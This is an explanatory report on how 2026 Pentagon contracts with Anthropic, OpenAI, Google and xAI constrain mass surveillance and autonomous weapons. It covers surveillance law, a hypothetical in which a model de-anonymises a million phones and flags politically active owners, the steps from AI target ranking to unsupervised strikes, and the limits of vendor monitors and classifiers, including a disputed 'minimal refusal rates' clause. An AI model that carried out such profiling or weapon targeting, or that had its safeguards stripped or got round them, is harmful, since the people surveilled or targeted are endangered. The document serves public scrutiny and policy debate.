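The Fourth Amendment generally requires the government to get a warrant from a judge before searching someone's private affairs. Courts long held that this protection did not cover records a person had left with a bank or phone company. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court made an exception, requiring the government to get a warrant to make phone companies hand over seven days of location records. On 29 June 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*, it extended the exception to a few hours of location data from Google, as UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explains. The justices left lower courts to decide whether the warrant in *Chatrie* was valid, according to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records*.

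In both cases the government had forced a company to produce the records. Federal agencies say they don't need a warrant when they buy the records instead. Neither ruling settled that point, according to Criminal Legal News' *Surveillance for Sale*, and Laperruque notes that the executive branch has never published its legal reasoning. *Chatrie* makes the agencies' position harder to defend, because the Court worried that location data could reveal a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally, and the data reveals just as much when the government buys it. But a voluntary sale may not be a "search." Until a court decides, Pentagon lawyers can treat the purchases as lawful.

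Under FISA, the law on wiretapping for intelligence purposes, the government must normally persuade a special court that a particular target is probably a foreign power or its agent. Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, removed that step for foreigners abroad. The court approved general procedures once a year, and the agencies chose the targets, nearly 350,000 in 2025. If a target and an American email each other, the agency gets the American's messages too. The government calls this incidental collection, and agencies may later search the database for Americans without a warrant. The FBI ran 7,413 such searches in 2025, down from 119,383 in 2022, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

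Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but collection under it continues. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing court approvals remain in force until they expire. The court reportedly gave its latest approval in March, and the Brennan Center calculates that this approval lasts until 17 March 2027. In mid-November, Congress had not decided whether to revive the law through the annual defense bill. Baratta's *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (2026) reports that Representative Jim Himes, a Democrat who supports the program, wants to renew it before the new Congress meets because he expects "a very different 702" afterwards.

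The courts may also change the rules. In February 2025 a federal trial court became the first to hold that searching Section 702 data for an American generally requires a warrant. *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement*, a Congressional Research Service report, described the case as still on appeal. None of this affects purchased data, such as phone records, because buying data does not involve intercepting it.

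Executive Order 12333 is broader and lets agencies collect communications overseas in bulk, without naming a target or getting a judge's approval. Under one program, the NSA recorded nearly every mobile phone call in the Bahamas and kept the recordings for 30 days, according to Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*. The military and intelligence agencies also rely on this order when they buy commercial data.

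The order requires a proper purpose, such as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, but the executive branch writes and oversees the detailed rules. Under a 2024 policy on purchased data, each agency decides for itself whether a dataset contains a "substantial" volume of Americans' personal information and so needs extra protection. On 5 June 2026, President Trump replaced the Biden administration's rules on AI in national security with a memorandum that requires respect for civil liberties and privacy law. The memorandum did not explain how agencies should comply, and a fuller framework was due in September.

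An office that searched purchased records to help the police investigate ordinary crimes might violate the Posse Comitatus Act. An office with a genuine intelligence purpose, or one protecting a base, would have a much better defense. The Privacy Act of 1974 generally bars federal agencies from keeping records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, such as speech and protest, but it has exceptions for authorized law enforcement and for records that a statute expressly permits.

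### A million phones and four suppliers

Suppose an office in a military combatant command buys a year of location records that apps collected from a million Americans' phones. The records contain device numbers instead of names. An officer asks a model to identify the phones' owners, work out who met whom and flag anyone who seems politically active.

The model could identify a phone's owner by checking who lives at the address where the phone is kept overnight. Two phones in the same back room every Tuesday evening suggest that their owners are meeting. The model could judge the owners' politics by comparing their movements with the dates of rallies and reading what they post online.

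Older software can do some of this by matching a name or phone number across databases. Just Security explains that language models can also recognize people from the content and style of their writing, and infer political views they haven't stated. But the models make mistakes, and one study Just Security cites found that five models overestimated the probability that their answers were correct by 20% to 60%. An officer who trusted the results could put people on a watchlist because they lived near a meeting hall.

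The law would probably not stop the purchase, at least as the government interprets it. It also would not clearly stop the officer from attaching names and mapping meetings.

Flagging political activity is riskier for the office, because of the Privacy Act and because an intelligence office needs a proper purpose, though a foreign connection could supply one. The Trump administration has designated some foreign groups as terrorist organizations, including alleged antifa affiliates in Europe. Just Security warns that this gives agencies an opening to investigate Americans with even remote ties to those groups. Whether the political search is legal might therefore depend on the reason the officer recorded for it.

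**Anthropic's ban** would cover the whole request to the model, even if the law allowed it. It would not stop the office from buying the records or analyzing them with other software. The policy's exact wording is not public, so it is unclear how many people surveillance must cover to count as "mass", but a million surely would. The harder problem is that Anthropic could not see or block the request, based on what the US District Court for the Northern District of California found.

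**OpenAI's original clauses** of 27 February would probably have allowed most of the request. The contract required any handling of "private information" in intelligence work to follow existing law, but the office could argue that openly sold data is not private. The contract also barred "unconstrained monitoring", but the office could point to a time limit or a supervisor's approval as a constraint. The best objection would have been the reference to Pentagon directives that require "a defined foreign intelligence purpose", which an officer who was simply curious about protesters would not have. But the contract applied this requirement only to "intelligence activities", so an office that described its work as protecting bases might have avoided it.

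OpenAI's Katrina Mulligan also said, according to an OpenAI researcher, that the contract did not cover work under Title 50, the part of the US Code that governs most of what the intelligence agencies do. Military operations generally come under Title 10, but the two kinds of work can look much alike, and an office in a combatant command could analyze the phone records under Title 10. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Nolan that excluding Title 50 work would narrow the permitted uses but "doesn't solve the problem".

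**OpenAI's additions of 2 March** would change the result, if they are in force. The second new sentence prohibits almost exactly what the officer set out to do, which was to profile Americans with purchased data. OpenAI could call this a breach, and its filters might block the request first. Its separate exclusion of the Pentagon's intelligence agencies would probably make no difference, since a combatant command is not one of them.

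**Google's reported wording** would not rule out the officer's request. It advises against domestic mass surveillance only without "appropriate human oversight and control", and here an officer is supervising the work. Even without supervision, the request probably wouldn't breach a clause that says only "should not". If one of Google's filters blocked the request, the Pentagon could ask the company to help adjust it. All of this wording comes from one unnamed source.

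**xAI's only known term** is the "all lawful use" standard, which an unnamed defense official confirmed. Nobody has reported a limit on surveillance. On that evidence, only the law would limit what the officer could ask of Grok, though Grok might still refuse some requests because of its training.

### How much the wording of OpenAI's clauses restricts

Most of the public argument is about OpenAI's additions, the only published terms that might stop the officer. Critics focus on the words "intentionally" and "deliberate". The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, points out that the government has for years called its mass collection of Americans' communications incidental, and therefore unintentional. A former Pentagon official who worked on military AI told The Intercept that the intent qualifier was "the get out of jail free card right there".

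The critics have a well-known precedent. In 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no, then added, "Not wittingly." Documents leaked by NSA contractor Edward Snowden soon showed the agency routinely collected Americans' records on a vast scale.

Laperruque gives an example close to the million phones. US Special Operations Command bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If only 1% of those users were American, the command acquired the movements of nearly a million Americans, arguably without "deliberate" tracking. An officer who bought the data to look for foreign militants could say that collecting the Americans' data was incidental, but that defense would be much weaker if the officer then asked the model about the Americans' politics.

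Some test of intent is reasonable, because otherwise a single American phone number in a foreign dataset could put the Pentagon in breach. But a clause could also cover surveillance that officials know will happen, even if it is not their aim. OpenAI's own summary of the additions is stricter than the text because it omits both disputed words. It says the company's tools "will not be used to conduct domestic surveillance of U.S. persons".

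The word "surveillance" itself may be a more serious weakness. According to Laperruque, the government has long held that it means only collecting data, so searching a database for an American is not surveillance. On that view, once the Pentagon owns the million records, the officer's request is just a query. Brad Carson, the former Army general counsel, doubted that the Pentagon would count it as surveillance if a model compiled dossiers on private citizens from federal and commercial databases. The published text does not define "tracking" or "monitoring", which might cover only watching someone over time and not a single search of old records.

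OpenAI has a good answer in the text, though it has not spelled it out. The second sentence mentions the "procurement or use" of commercial data, and "use" would add very little if only collection counted. The Pentagon could reply that the sentence records only what it "understands" the limit to mean, but it would be awkward for the Pentagon to disown its own written interpretation of the contract in court.

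The phrase "consistent with applicable laws" could plausibly mean either that the ban fits with existing law or that it covers only what existing law already forbids. EFF fears the second meaning, because the government has interpreted "applicable law" loosely enough to approve mass surveillance. But the second meaning would make the reference to commercial data almost pointless, since the government thinks it may lawfully buy and use such data. A court that tried to give every phrase some effect would therefore have reason to prefer the first meaning.

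The original clause contains the word "unconstrained", and OpenAI has not said it removed that clause. EFF asks what the word means "and according to whom". The word is less of a problem now that the additions don't include that qualifier, but a Pentagon lawyer could still argue that the original clause shows what kind of monitoring both sides had in mind.

The term "US persons", as FISA defines it, does not cover a foreign student in Boston or an immigrant without legal status, although the Fourth Amendment may protect both. OpenAI's additions also mention "nationals", which adds few people. A dataset of phones doesn't list citizenship, so an office that wanted to exclude US persons would first have to identify the owners, which would involve much of the profiling that the clause is supposed to prevent.

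OpenAI replies that the wording is only one of several protections. Asked whether the Pentagon could use its models for mass surveillance of US persons, it answered that "we are confident that this cannot happen", citing its safeguards, its staff's involvement, the contract and existing law. The law is the weakest of these protections for purchased data. The safeguards could protect better, but only if they recognized the officer's request as surveillance.

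### Evidence of actual use

There is plenty of evidence that the Pentagon buys data on Americans, but no public evidence that it has used Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok to profile them in bulk. Besides the prayer-app records and the Defense Intelligence Agency's phone locations, several branches of the military have reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by more than 100 billion records a day and sometimes includes browsing histories and the contents of messages. Wyden told The Intercept that the Pentagon had "both purchased and analyzed" vast amounts of Americans' data for years. Most of these disclosures date from 2020 and 2021, and the current scale of the purchases is unknown.

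Michael's demand in the last hours of the talks with Anthropic suggests that the Pentagon wanted to be able to use a model on such data, but it doesn't prove that officials had a program ready. A department that wants no limits beyond the law would object to this limit even if it had no plans for the data.

US Customs and Border Protection used location data from online advertising to track phones, according to an internal document described in *CBP Tapped Into the Online Advertising Ecosystem To Track Peoples’ Movements* (Cox, 2026). The agency belongs to the Department of Homeland Security, so the Pentagon's AI contracts have little bearing on what it may do. But the military has also spied on domestic politics. During the Vietnam War, an Army intelligence program used some 1,500 agents and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans, including civil rights and antiwar activists. Much of the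 information that the Army needed agents to gather can now be bought.

### What would settle the question

Congress could settle most of this question by restricting data purchases. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would bar federal agencies, including the Pentagon, from buying certain sensitive data that they would otherwise need a warrant to get. Phone location data is an obvious candidate after *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*. The officer could not then buy a million records to analyze, whichever company supplied the model. The House passed the bill in 2024, but the Senate did not take it up. A similar proposal, the Government Surveillance Reform Act, was still pending in July 2026.

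After *Chatrie*, Don Bell of The Constitution Project told CyberScoop that Congress needed to outlaw warrantless data purchases. On 12 November, EFF and more than 25 other groups again asked Congress to close the gap. They also want to require warrants for searches of Section 702 data, but that would not affect data from brokers. A ban on future purchases might still leave agencies free to search data they already own, so a complete law would also have to cover analysis.

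It would also have to address how models search. Under the Section 702 rules, an analyst who types in an American's name or email address triggers restrictions and leaves a record. A model can find the same person without a name or email address. If an analyst asks who is organizing a protest, the model can identify someone whose messages never use the word "protest." Just Security has called on Congress to require agencies to show that their privacy rules still work when a model does the searching.

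Even without a new statute, it would help if the Pentagon published its legal reasoning for buying location data and disclosed roughly how many Americans its datasets cover. *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?* (Sherman, 2026) argues that Congress should require federal law enforcement to disclose what data it buys and how it uses it. Congress could extend that requirement to the military, with exceptions for particular operations.

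Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department national security lawyer, told The Intercept that OpenAI could clarify the matter only by releasing the text of its contract. The most useful part would be a definition of "surveillance". If the definition included searching data that the Pentagon already holds, the officer's request would clearly breach the contract. Publishing the definition would reveal nothing about any operation.

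## What the terms permit in autonomous weapons

No statute forbids autonomous weapons, so a contract that allows any lawful use leaves the Pentagon bound by the law of war and its own rules. The main Pentagon rule is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). OpenAI's contract cites it by number, and Under Secretary Emil Michael offered to acknowledge it and other policies in writing when he negotiated with Anthropic.

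### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Under the Directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, once switched on, it can "select and engage targets" without further input from an operator. It counts as autonomous even if an operator is watching and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, though its software may find, track and prioritize possible targets and time the shot.

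The Directive bans neither kind. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a think-tank commentary on the 2012 edition, notes that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in Pentagon policy. The 2023 edition is 24 pages, up from 15, but advocates and experts told Breaking Defense that it added no major new limits.

Instead, designers of both kinds of weapon must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Directive does not define "appropriate". According to the Congressional Research Service, a person must decide how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but the weapon can then operate by itself. American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the standard was deliberately vague because the right level of judgment depends on the circumstances, according to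 Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. A commander who releases drones over open sea, where the only vessels are enemy warships, might exercise enough judgment before launch, but releasing them over a city would require much more.

The testing requirements are more concrete. Both kinds of weapon must go through "rigorous" checks of their hardware and software and through realistic trials against an enemy who adapts. A weapon that cannot finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended must break off or ask the operator for instructions. The Directive also calls for technology that the relevant staff can audit and explain, which is hard to achieve with a large language model. In Anthropic's lawsuit, the government itself compared Claude with other "black box" models.

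Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use in operations. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second. Among other things, they check that the design allows for human judgment and takes account of the risk to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. Michael, who negotiated with the AI companies, is the under secretary for research and engineering, so he also has to approve the development of such weapons.

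If a weapon's algorithms change so much that it falls outside the original approval, it needs both reviews again. That could conflict with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's wish to give troops the latest commercial models within 30 days of release. A new version of Gemini or ChatGPT may behave quite differently from the last, and the Directive does not explain how to judge whether the difference is substantial.

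All semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review. So are autonomous weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and the targets are objects, not people. A defense against the drone swarm in Michael's example, which approaches a base full of sleeping soldiers, appears to fit this second exemption, so the existing rules already gave it an easier route to approval than an offensive autonomous weapon.

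The deputy secretary of defense may waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need", and any of the reviewing officials may request the waiver. The waiver does not cover the separate requirements for testing and human judgment, but those are also Pentagon policy, which the department can change. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) urged the Pentagon to limit waivers and make its reviews transparent. It also noted that the Directive does not apply to the CIA, which has been actively involved in using armed drones.

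Outsiders know little about how the review process works. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that the Pentagon refused to discuss the review of any particular weapon. Just Security knew of no report that the United States had deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, but the Pentagon has not directly denied deploying one. Congress should know more, because a 2024 law requires the defense secretary to report every year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons the military has approved and deployed.

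### A limit that moves with the policy

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, required the Pentagon to update the Directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and to review it every year. There is no public sign that the Pentagon has issued a new version, so the January 2023 text appears to remain in force. The defense secretary must notify the congressional defense committees of any change within 30 days, but that notice need not be public.

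The memorandum does not make clear whether the new rules should be looser or stricter. Trump asked for reliable, controllable AI systems that "respect the chain of command", but also for an end to "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days was enough time to analyze the risks to American troops. He asked Hegseth how the new version would prevent friendly fire, including by semi-autonomous weapons.

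The Pentagon is preparing to use many more uncrewed weapons. Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in September, and an internal memo of 30 November calls for it to begin operating on 1 October 2027. If Congress does not pass the necessary legislation, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo, quoted in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Many drones have a human pilot and are not autonomous in the Directive's sense, but a force with very large numbers of them will have a strong reason to reduce the number of pilots it needs.

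This matters most for OpenAI, because its contract bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Directive requires human judgment, which the Congressional Research Service distinguishes from control. A Pentagon lawyer could therefore argue that no policy requires human control of a weapon that has passed the senior review.

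The clause still has some force. Commanders must use a weapon as the Pentagon approved it, so if the approval is only for semi-autonomous use, an operator has to choose the targets. Letting ChatGPT choose them would then breach OpenAI's contract as well as the Directive. But this protection can end without any change to the contract or the Directive. It ends for any weapon that the three officials approve for autonomous use, and it may also end if the deputy secretary waives their review.

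A new Directive could weaken the clause further. If it let a single four-star commander approve autonomous weapons, far more weapons could operate without human control, and OpenAI's models could direct them. OpenAI claims that its contract freezes the rules. The published text supports this claim better for testing than for human control, because the sentence on testing cites the Directive of 25 January 2023 by date, while the sentence on human control refers only to "Department policy". Even if the contract does freeze the 2023 rules, those rules allow autonomous weapons.

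OpenAI's clause has one advantage over a bare any-lawful-use clause. An officer who ignored a Pentagon directive might still be acting lawfully, because a directive is not a statute. On the terms reported so far, OpenAI could then claim a breach, but Google and xAI could not.

### From ranking targets to firing without approval

Suppose a drone films enemy vehicles moving through a valley. A model examines the video, picks out 40 of them and ranks them by military importance. At first, an officer studies the footage of each vehicle before approving a strike. As the pace rises, the officer approves each strike in a few seconds, and later approves the whole batch with one click. Finally, the military stops requiring approval, and armed drones attack whatever the model ranks highest.

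Under the Directive, a weapon remains semi-autonomous even if a person approves each vehicle in seconds, because that person is still selecting the targets. The Directive requires an interface that helps operators make "informed and appropriate decisions", but sets no minimum time for making them.

Approval of a batch of targets is harder to classify. The Directive lets an operator select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks. A general type of target, such as every tank of a certain model, does not count as one. So an officer who approves a list of the 40 vehicles in the video has selected the targets, but if the officer approves "all armored vehicles in the valley", the weapon that finds and attacks them is autonomous.

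Just Security describes a case in between, in which a commander sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. It is unclear whether the drones may search the area for tanks that seem to have belonged to the formation. If they may, software is choosing the targets, even though the commander has formally chosen them already.

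The table shows how each company's wording would apply. Anthropic's column relies on its public statements and court filings because its full policy is secret, and OpenAI's relies on the clauses it published. Google's wording comes from one unnamed source, and xAI's only known term comes from an unnamed official.

| Human role | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studies each target | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed if lawful |
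| Approves each target in seconds | Allowed | Allowed | Perhaps advised against | Allowed if lawful |
| Approves a list of particular targets | Probably allowed | Allowed | Perhaps advised against | Allowed if lawful |
| Approves a type of target | Perhaps forbidden | Forbidden unless the weapon may operate autonomously | Perhaps advised against | Allowed if lawful |
| Approves nothing | Forbidden | Forbidden unless the weapon may operate autonomously | Advised against | Allowed if lawful |

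Only Anthropic's wording clearly forbids the last step even when the Pentagon has approved it. The broad ban described in its appeal would probably cover cases where an officer approves only a type of target, but Amodei's narrower definition probably would not, because an officer who chooses the type of target and the area is not entirely out of the loop.

OpenAI's stated red line would also forbid the last step, but its published contract clause is narrower. Google's sentence comes closest to covering the officer who approves each strike in seconds, because it mentions target selection, but it is only advisory for the Pentagon.

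Moving along this sequence may not require new equipment. Just Security cites the Altius drone, made by the American weapons company Anduril. Anduril markets it as able to carry out a whole mission under human supervision, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to approve each attack. The Directive addresses this by requiring the senior review for any weapon with an autonomous mode, even if it also has a semi-autonomous one. This rule works only if the military treats the model and the drones as parts of one weapon.

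### Whether cloud-only deployment excludes autonomous weapons

OpenAI says it supplies its models only from data centers, so they could not power fully autonomous weapons, which need the model to run on the drone or other device itself (edge deployment).

OpenAI's terms, as the company describes them, would keep ChatGPT out of some autonomous weapons, namely those that run their software on board. An enemy can jam a drone's radio link, and a drone that depends on a distant data center can then no longer choose targets. According to Just Security, Russia deployed the V2U in February 2025, an attack drone with sensors and software on board so that it can work without radio control. It can reportedly select and attack targets by itself.

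But the software that chooses a weapon's targets does not have to be on the weapon. A drone could film an airfield and send the video to a data center, where a model picks out the parked aircraft and passes their coordinates to a missile battery. The missile needs only ordinary guidance to reach a fixed point. If no person has to approve the launch, the combination fits the Directive's definition of an autonomous weapon, which covers systems that select and attack targets without an operator and does not specify where the software runs.

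The Pentagon might answer that the model is planning software and only the missile is a weapon. The Directive excludes systems that "are not weapon systems", but it is unclear what that exclusion covers. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the software that runs the kill chain as a weapon system in its own right, which would require a new definition. Just Security also finds it unclear how the Directive applies to AI agents that plan operations and propose attacks.

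OpenAI's cloud argument fails on either view. If the model and the missile together count as an autonomous weapon, a model in the cloud can help power one. If they do not, the rules on autonomous weapons would not cover the model even when it chooses targets, and OpenAI's clause may not either. The argument is weakest for planned strikes on fixed targets such as buildings and runways, where a few seconds' delay or a brief loss of connection matters little.

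Because the models run in the cloud, OpenAI can filter requests. It could train a classifier to block every request to rank targets, but that would also block work that its contract allows. A more selective filter would struggle, because the video and the ranked list may look the same whether an officer spends ten minutes reviewing each vehicle or nobody reviews them at all. Any human review happens after the model answers, so a classifier limited to the model's inputs and outputs would not detect it, though OpenAI's engineers might learn about it from the staff they work with.

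### Maven and the Minab school strike

The war on Iran, which the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026, provides the best public evidence of how quickly the military now handles AI-assisted targeting. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, which Newsweek published in November, reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. In his sworn statement about Grok, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, gave a figure of 2,000 targets in 96 hours.

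A thousand strikes in a day is about one every 86 seconds, but officers may have had longer than that for each decision. If 20 teams had worked in parallel around the clock, each would have had almost half an hour per target, and planners may have prepared many of the targets before the war. Neither figure shows whether human approval was a real check. That would require data on how long people spent checking each target, how often officers rejected Maven's suggestions and how many targets they approved at once.

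An American strike killed about 120 children at a school in the Iranian city of Minab. According to Newsweek, press reports based on accounts from US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Palantir, which supplies Maven, said there was no evidence that its software was at fault.

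These explanations can all be true. If a database still lists a school as a military building, software that relies on it may rank the school as a target, and a careful analyst using the same records may do the same. More time makes a difference if newer images or a colleague's warning could have corrected the mistake. Reports of ignored warnings suggest that someone had relevant information, but they don't show whether haste, trust in the software or something else kept others from acting on it.

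Claude's role in the strike, if any, is unknown. The Next Web reported in June that Maven was running Claude at the time. But Maven combines many tools, and nobody has publicly shown that Claude handled the data on the school or recommended the strike. Amodei said he did not know whether Claude had played a part, and added that a human makes the final decision.

Even if Claude did suggest the school as a target, that would probably not have broken Anthropic's rules. Anthropic's two prohibitions were still part of its terms when the war began, but a strike that a person approved was not fully autonomous, however briefly that person reviewed it. OpenAI's published clause would not have forbidden the strike either. The strike might have gone against Google's reported wording, which is advisory, if the oversight was inadequate. Under the one known term of xAI's agreement, whether the use was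 allowed would have depended on the law of war.

Lawmakers have begun to look at this kind of targeting. Warren asked Hegseth in July whether the Pentagon uses AI at any stage of target selection and, if so, which tools. A House version of the annual defense bill would require guidelines for AI used to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The bill expressly includes systems that develop targets or recommend attacks, so it would cover a system whose ranked list an officer approves in seconds. As the magazine describes it, the bill leaves the Pentagon to write the guidelines.

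## Who can check or enforce a limit on a classified network

To hold the Pentagon to a limit, a company has to notice when someone breaks it, then either block the use or respond afterwards. A supplier can read its own records on an ordinary network, but on a classified one it sees only what the contract and the equipment allow. The public knows most about Anthropic's position, because its lawsuit put sworn statements about Claude Gov on the record.

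### Anthropic: firm prohibitions, no view of the network

The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic trains the model to follow human intentions, runs safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene, and requires customers to accept a usage policy. Claude Gov had only some of these protections. Its monitor could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the risk scores or the prompts.

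Only Claude Gov's training could therefore have made it refuse a forbidden request. If it had answered one, Anthropic would have learned of this only from an official, a contractor or a journalist.

Anthropic's contractual tie to the Pentagon was also less direct than the public dispute suggested. The court says the Pentagon's "platform partners" accepted the policy, meaning companies such as Palantir that built Claude into their own software. If the Pentagon broke a rule, Anthropic's complaint might therefore have been against the partner. The public record does not show what the partner would have owed Anthropic.

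Anthropic also could not have switched the model off, and could have updated it only by training a replacement. Its main leverage was presumably withholding the next model, but the Pentagon could have kept using the old one.

Anthropic could still ask questions, but doing so carried a risk. In the memorandum justifying the company's designation as a supply chain risk, Under Secretary Emil Michael complained that its leaders had "questioned the use of their technology" during active operations. The court found that the government's record did not show whether the question concerned Claude's abilities, the law or morality.

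Michael's memorandum also warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a war, but the government later backed away from that claim. A company that cannot access a model cannot sabotage it, and for the same reason cannot check how the military uses it or enforce limits on that use.

The prohibitions still have some value. A Pentagon lawyer may advise against a prohibited use, and an official who goes ahead anyway has to ignore a written term. The Pentagon spent months trying to remove Anthropic's two prohibitions, which suggests it expected them to constrain it.

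### OpenAI: narrower terms, more control

OpenAI claims much more power to enforce its published clauses, although they forbid less. It says its cloud deployment and classifiers let it "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed", and that its cleared engineers provide a further check. If this is accurate, OpenAI could detect some breaches, block them and terminate the agreement afterwards.

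The evidence for this is mostly OpenAI's own account. The redacted "System Oversight" section of the released contract might support it, but the heading could refer either to OpenAI's oversight of how the Pentagon uses the models or to the Pentagon's oversight of OpenAI's system.

Even if the safeguards worked, secrecy would make it harder for a company to respond to misuse. If a classifier flagged a suspicious request, only people with the right clearance could investigate it, and even they would not normally have access to every secret program. An engineer might be unable to describe the problem to the executives who would decide whether to end the contract. If the executives did end it, they might be unable to tell the public why.

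Termination would also stop the Pentagon's fuel planning along with any forbidden surveillance, so a company will probably reserve it for a serious breach. OpenAI has not said whether it could take a milder step, such as suspending one office's access. But because OpenAI runs the models itself, ending the agreement might at least end the Pentagon's use of them, which Anthropic could not have achieved.

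Michael's memorandum called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat", partly because it wrongly attributed to the company a power over deployed models. By then the Pentagon had signed with OpenAI, which claims to have something much closer to that power.

OpenAI also says the Pentagon planned to set up a working group of AI companies, cloud providers and its own policy and operational staff. Such a group might settle whether a use is acceptable before anyone tries it. But OpenAI describes it as a forum for dialogue and does not say its members could inspect anything.

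### Google and xAI

Google reportedly must help adjust its filters, so they might block a forbidden use only until the Pentagon asked for a change. Even if Google discovered that its AI was being used for mass surveillance or in an autonomous weapon, it would have little basis for claiming a breach because the agreement's wording is advisory.

xAI's powers over Grok are unknown. The table sets out the answers for all four companies, with the evidence for each.

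| Company | Can it see a breach? | Can it stop one? | What can it do afterwards? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, before the 2026 ban | Not directly | Only through refusals trained into the model | Probably withhold new models | Court findings; the remedy is an inference |
| OpenAI | Yes, it says | Yes, it says | Terminate the contract | Company statements |
| Google | Unknown | Perhaps, until the government asks for a change | Unknown | One unnamed source |
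| xAI | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | No published terms |

Anthropic had the strongest written limits, while OpenAI claims to have the strongest means of enforcement. Nobody has shown that any of the four companies had both a firm prohibition and the means to enforce it. OpenAI's March additions on surveillance come closest, if they are in force and the company's safeguards work as described.

### The "minimal refusal rates" document

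OpenAI's claim depends on its models sometimes refusing Pentagon requests. One file The Intercept obtained through its lawsuit appeared to show the company agreeing to nearly the opposite.

The file was an updated contract labeled "P00003", which expanded OpenAI's 2025 prototype deal. OpenAI's work had to include testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models" for "national security problem sets". The document defined these as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". It did not specify the problem sets or which requests the models should stop refusing. A separate paper, signed by both sides on 6 February 2026, indicated that OpenAI had agreed that day to an expanded version of P00003.

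There were good reasons to take the file as genuine. The Intercept had asked the Pentagon for final, signed contracts and told it to leave out drafts. None of the released documents was marked as a draft. When reporters asked about this file, the Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that it was the signed version.

Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told reporters to disregard the confirmation because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. Trevor Tiedeman, a special assistant in Michael's office, then suggested there might be "some stray voltage or wires crossing". He promised a full account of how the mistake happened, but stopped answering questions. Days later the lawyer said the file was not the final version and the government would share the correct one, but gave no definite date. The corrected document does not appear to be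 public.

OpenAI spokesman Nate Evans said the company had "never agreed to contract language requiring 'minimal refusal rates'". He said the Pentagon proposed the wording, OpenAI rejected it and the Pentagon removed it. Pentagon spokesman Jacob Bliss gave a narrower denial, saying the phrase did not appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI. That leaves open whether an earlier contract contained it or the current one uses other words for the same thing.

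If the first confirmation was right, OpenAI agreed to supply models that rarely refuse, and three weeks later told the public that it would keep its safeguards. Evans's statement would then be false. The models might still have had some protection, because OpenAI can train a model to refuse very little and still run a separate classifier that blocks its answers. But Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that the phrase probably meant "little or no safeguards on the model being used".

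If OpenAI's account is right, the company deserves some credit for refusing a demand to weaken its models and still getting the contract. The document signed on 6 February is consistent with that account if the two sides signed a corrected text under the same number. But the Pentagon had wanted a model that would rarely refuse its requests, and it could ask for one again.

The redacted passage on mission models in the 27 February contract might show which refusals, if any, OpenAI agreed to remove. On the public evidence, OpenAI's account is plausible but unproved. Releasing the corrected document would probably settle the matter.

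### Does the contract freeze the law?

Even a company that can see how the Pentagon uses its models needs a fixed rule to judge that use against. OpenAI says its contract provides one by referring to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons "as they exist today", which it says means the Pentagon must still meet today's standards even if those laws or policies change.

This would matter most for rules that the executive branch can change alone. OpenAI's contract requires intelligence work to comply with "applicable DoD directives requiring a defined foreign intelligence purpose". The Pentagon could withdraw those directives, and an office could then use ChatGPT to search Americans' private information without such a purpose. The office would still be in breach if the contract froze the directives. But if the contract follows the rules as they change, the office could reply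 that no such directive was applicable any more.

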